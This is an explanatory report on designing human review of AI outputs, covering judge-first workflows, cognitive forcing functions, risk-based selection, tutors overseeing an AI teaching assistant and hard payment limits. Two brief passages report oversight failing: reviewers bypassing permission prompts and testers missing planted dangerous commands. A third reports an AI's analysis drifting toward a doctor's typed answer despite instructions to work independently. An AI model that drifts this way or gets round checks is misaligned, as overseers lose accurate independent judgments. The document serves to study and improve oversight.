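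With those figures, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and few companies would use such an AI. But a missed error can cost far more than a false block. Suppose the invoice reviewer showed the same differences, 3% of payments were wrong, and costs were unchanged. Judging first would then prevent losses of 0.03 × 4% × £1,000 = £1.20 per invoice and add 0.97 × 2% × £10 = £0.19 in false-block costs. It would be worthwhile if it added less than about two minutes to her review of each invoice.

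The veterinary radiologists took about the same time either way. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial with 70 doctors, those who judged first took 57 seconds longer per case than those who saw the AI's answer first. That difference could be chance, but it rose to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the procedure. Doctors who judged first scored 82% and the others scored 85%, which could also be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better. The AI alone scored about as well as either group, so these doctors had little to gain by staying independent of it.

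People who judge first also tend to stick to their answer. The veterinary radiologists revised only 5% of the findings on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. So in the invoice pipeline, it may be better to send disagreements to a second person than to ask the reviewer to reconsider. The machine also shouldn't be given the reviewer's answer before it produces its own. Everett and colleagues found signs that the AI's analysis shifted towards what the doctor had typed, despite instructions to work independently.

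### Making people think before they accept advice

Judging first is one of several **cognitive forcing functions**, design features that make people reason before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, gave advice with an explanation. Some people saw the advice immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button or wait 30 seconds before they saw it.

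When the AI was wrong, 8% of people who saw its advice right away picked the right ingredient, compared with 27% of those with a forcing function and 49% of those with no AI. Forcing functions therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. They didn't reduce accuracy across all the questions, which was 57% with forcing and 56% without.

People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing an interface. But a company can't ignore it, because frustrated reviewers may look for a way around the check, as many programmers did with permission prompts. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that every design that slowed people down raised mental demand, effort and frustration compared with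 ordinary ChatGPT.

Sometimes the extra effort saves time later. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 398 people in which one version of a chatbot wouldn't write an essay for users until they had stated a position and a supporting argument. These users spent longer writing than users of an ordinary chatbot, but less time afterwards checking AI-written passages for errors, and their total time was about the same. They were about as accurate at spotting errors as people who got full access after the same delay regardless of what they had written, so the gain was mainly in speed.

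None of this directly addresses the rarity of errors. Becker and colleagues list earlier failed attempts to help people find rare targets, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at.

### Sending the reviewer less

When a reviewer has too little time, the company can send her fewer items and choose them better. In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 invoices are wrong, and one reviewer has time to check 1,200 properly. If the company picks the 1,200 at random, she catches about 29 errors. If it uses a risk score to pick them, and the selection includes 80% of the wrong invoices, she sees 240 errors and catches 192 in the same number of hours. The Swedish screening trial used this approach to cut radiologists' readings by 44%.

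The other 60 wrong invoices are among the 8,800 she never sees. A random sample of 100 of those would on average contain less than one error, so the company would need a very large audit to learn what the risk score misses. Planting errors before the scoring step is faster. The company also has to test whether the reviewer pays more attention to the selected items, because she may not. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only escalated actions blocked no more of the bad ones than people who saw everything.

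Reviewing a plan also gives people less to read, since one plan can replace dozens of separate approvals. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes, such as a missing step, in AI plans for writing tasks to see whether people would catch them. Among 214 people, those who answered questions about a plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer mistakes than those who answered "what if" questions about changing a step. But they didn't do significantly better than people who answered no questions, and in an adjusted analysis their feedback was less accurate, so it's unclear whether such questions help people review plans.

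Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. This should help when reviewers tire, but in the planted-command study testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

### Three months of overseeing an AI tutor

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, while real reviewers do the job for months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI teaching assistant that 159 students used for their weekly exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

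At the first workshop, tutors described the work as boring, and most doubted that their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it had no effect on the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to see how good the feedback was before letting it affect students. The check was therefore nominal during that time, though it may have been useful preparation.

In week 9 the researchers used the feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions, telling it to keep explanations short and give away less in its hints. They also added five features to the tutors' interface:

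- a filter for choosing which conversations to read
- a list of conversations saved for later
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- messages to students.

Tutors most valued the filter, which made the work less monotonous, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, all but one felt more competent at the task than before. But they still didn't know whether their feedback mattered, because the assistant had changed only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between overseers' actions and the results.

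Tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, and Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to. Until then, nobody can measure a catch rate, because there is no agreement on what counts as an error.

The study had no comparison group, tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and nobody measured whether they found more problems, so it is better evidence about what makes oversight bearable than about what makes it effective. The two can conflict, because tutors used the filter to find the most stimulating conversations, which aren't necessarily the ones where the assistant went wrong.

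### Limits that no approval can lift

A company can also reduce how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose its bank refuses to send more than £5,000 to any account added in the past week, or more than £20,000 a day to all such accounts together, no matter who approves the payment. A fraudster using new accounts can then take at most £20,000 a day. Without the daily limit, he could split a large payment among several accounts.

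The limit protects against a reviewer who is exhausted or has been deceived, which better screens and shorter shifts can't fully do. It works only if she can't raise it herself on the day, because otherwise a fraudster could persuade her to do that first. The company might require two people and a day's wait for any change to the limit.

The limit also holds up legitimate payments. A supplier who has just changed banks will wait a week for a large sum, even if the reviewer has phoned to confirm the account. Somebody also has to foresee the danger, and a limit on new accounts does not stop inflated invoices from an existing supplier. Faas and colleagues point out that no empirical research has yet examined how people experience overseeing a system by setting limits in advance.

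### When to drop the check

After trying the repairs that fit the problem, the company should measure the check's value again. If it is still negative, automatic approval would be better, even though some wrong payments will get through.

The other reason to drop a human check is that an automated reviewer does as well. A small test that finds no significant difference isn't enough to show this. In Everett and colleagues' trial, for example, the score for the AI alone came from only 30 answers. A company should decide beforehand how much worse a result it would accept, as the researchers did in the Swedish screening trial, and then test enough cases to rule out anything worse.

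A company should also look at which errors its automated reviewer misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93, so a company may do better with several different automated reviewers than with one. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. An experienced person might notice that something is missing, but Litvak didn't test people. He also didn't measure false alarms, which add up when a company combines several systems.

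People can stay in the pipeline after the check is dropped. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which somebody watches results over a longer period and retrains or redesigns the system. The finance reviewer could stop approving payments and instead investigate the errors that got through.

### Reasons to keep a check that rarely intervenes

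A check that rarely intervenes may still be worth keeping if it could stop a rare catastrophe, but only if the reviewer would recognise one. Before relying on her, the company should plant a few realistic examples among the cases she reviews. If she approves them, the size of the possible loss is a reason to find better protection.

The reviewer may also catch errors that nobody designed a classifier for, such as an invoice for a building site that closed in March. To do this, she needs evidence the software lacks and time to use it.

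Accountability is a weaker reason to keep a routine approval, because a reviewer who couldn't have stopped an error only takes the blame for it. A manager who decided to automate the payments, who set the limits and who receives the error reports can answer for the system without approving each payment.

Customers' right to be heard requires a person who can change the decision, but that person need not be involved until someone objects. Where the law also requires a person in the original decision, the company can't drop that step just because it does more harm than good, and has to make it effective.

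Maintaining people's skills can justify human work that doesn't improve current outcomes. Clicking "approve" gives people little practice at processing invoices themselves, which they will have to do if the planner fails. The company could instead have each member of the finance team process a batch of invoices every week without seeing the planner's answers, then compare the two sets of results. This would work even if the company had removed the human approval step.
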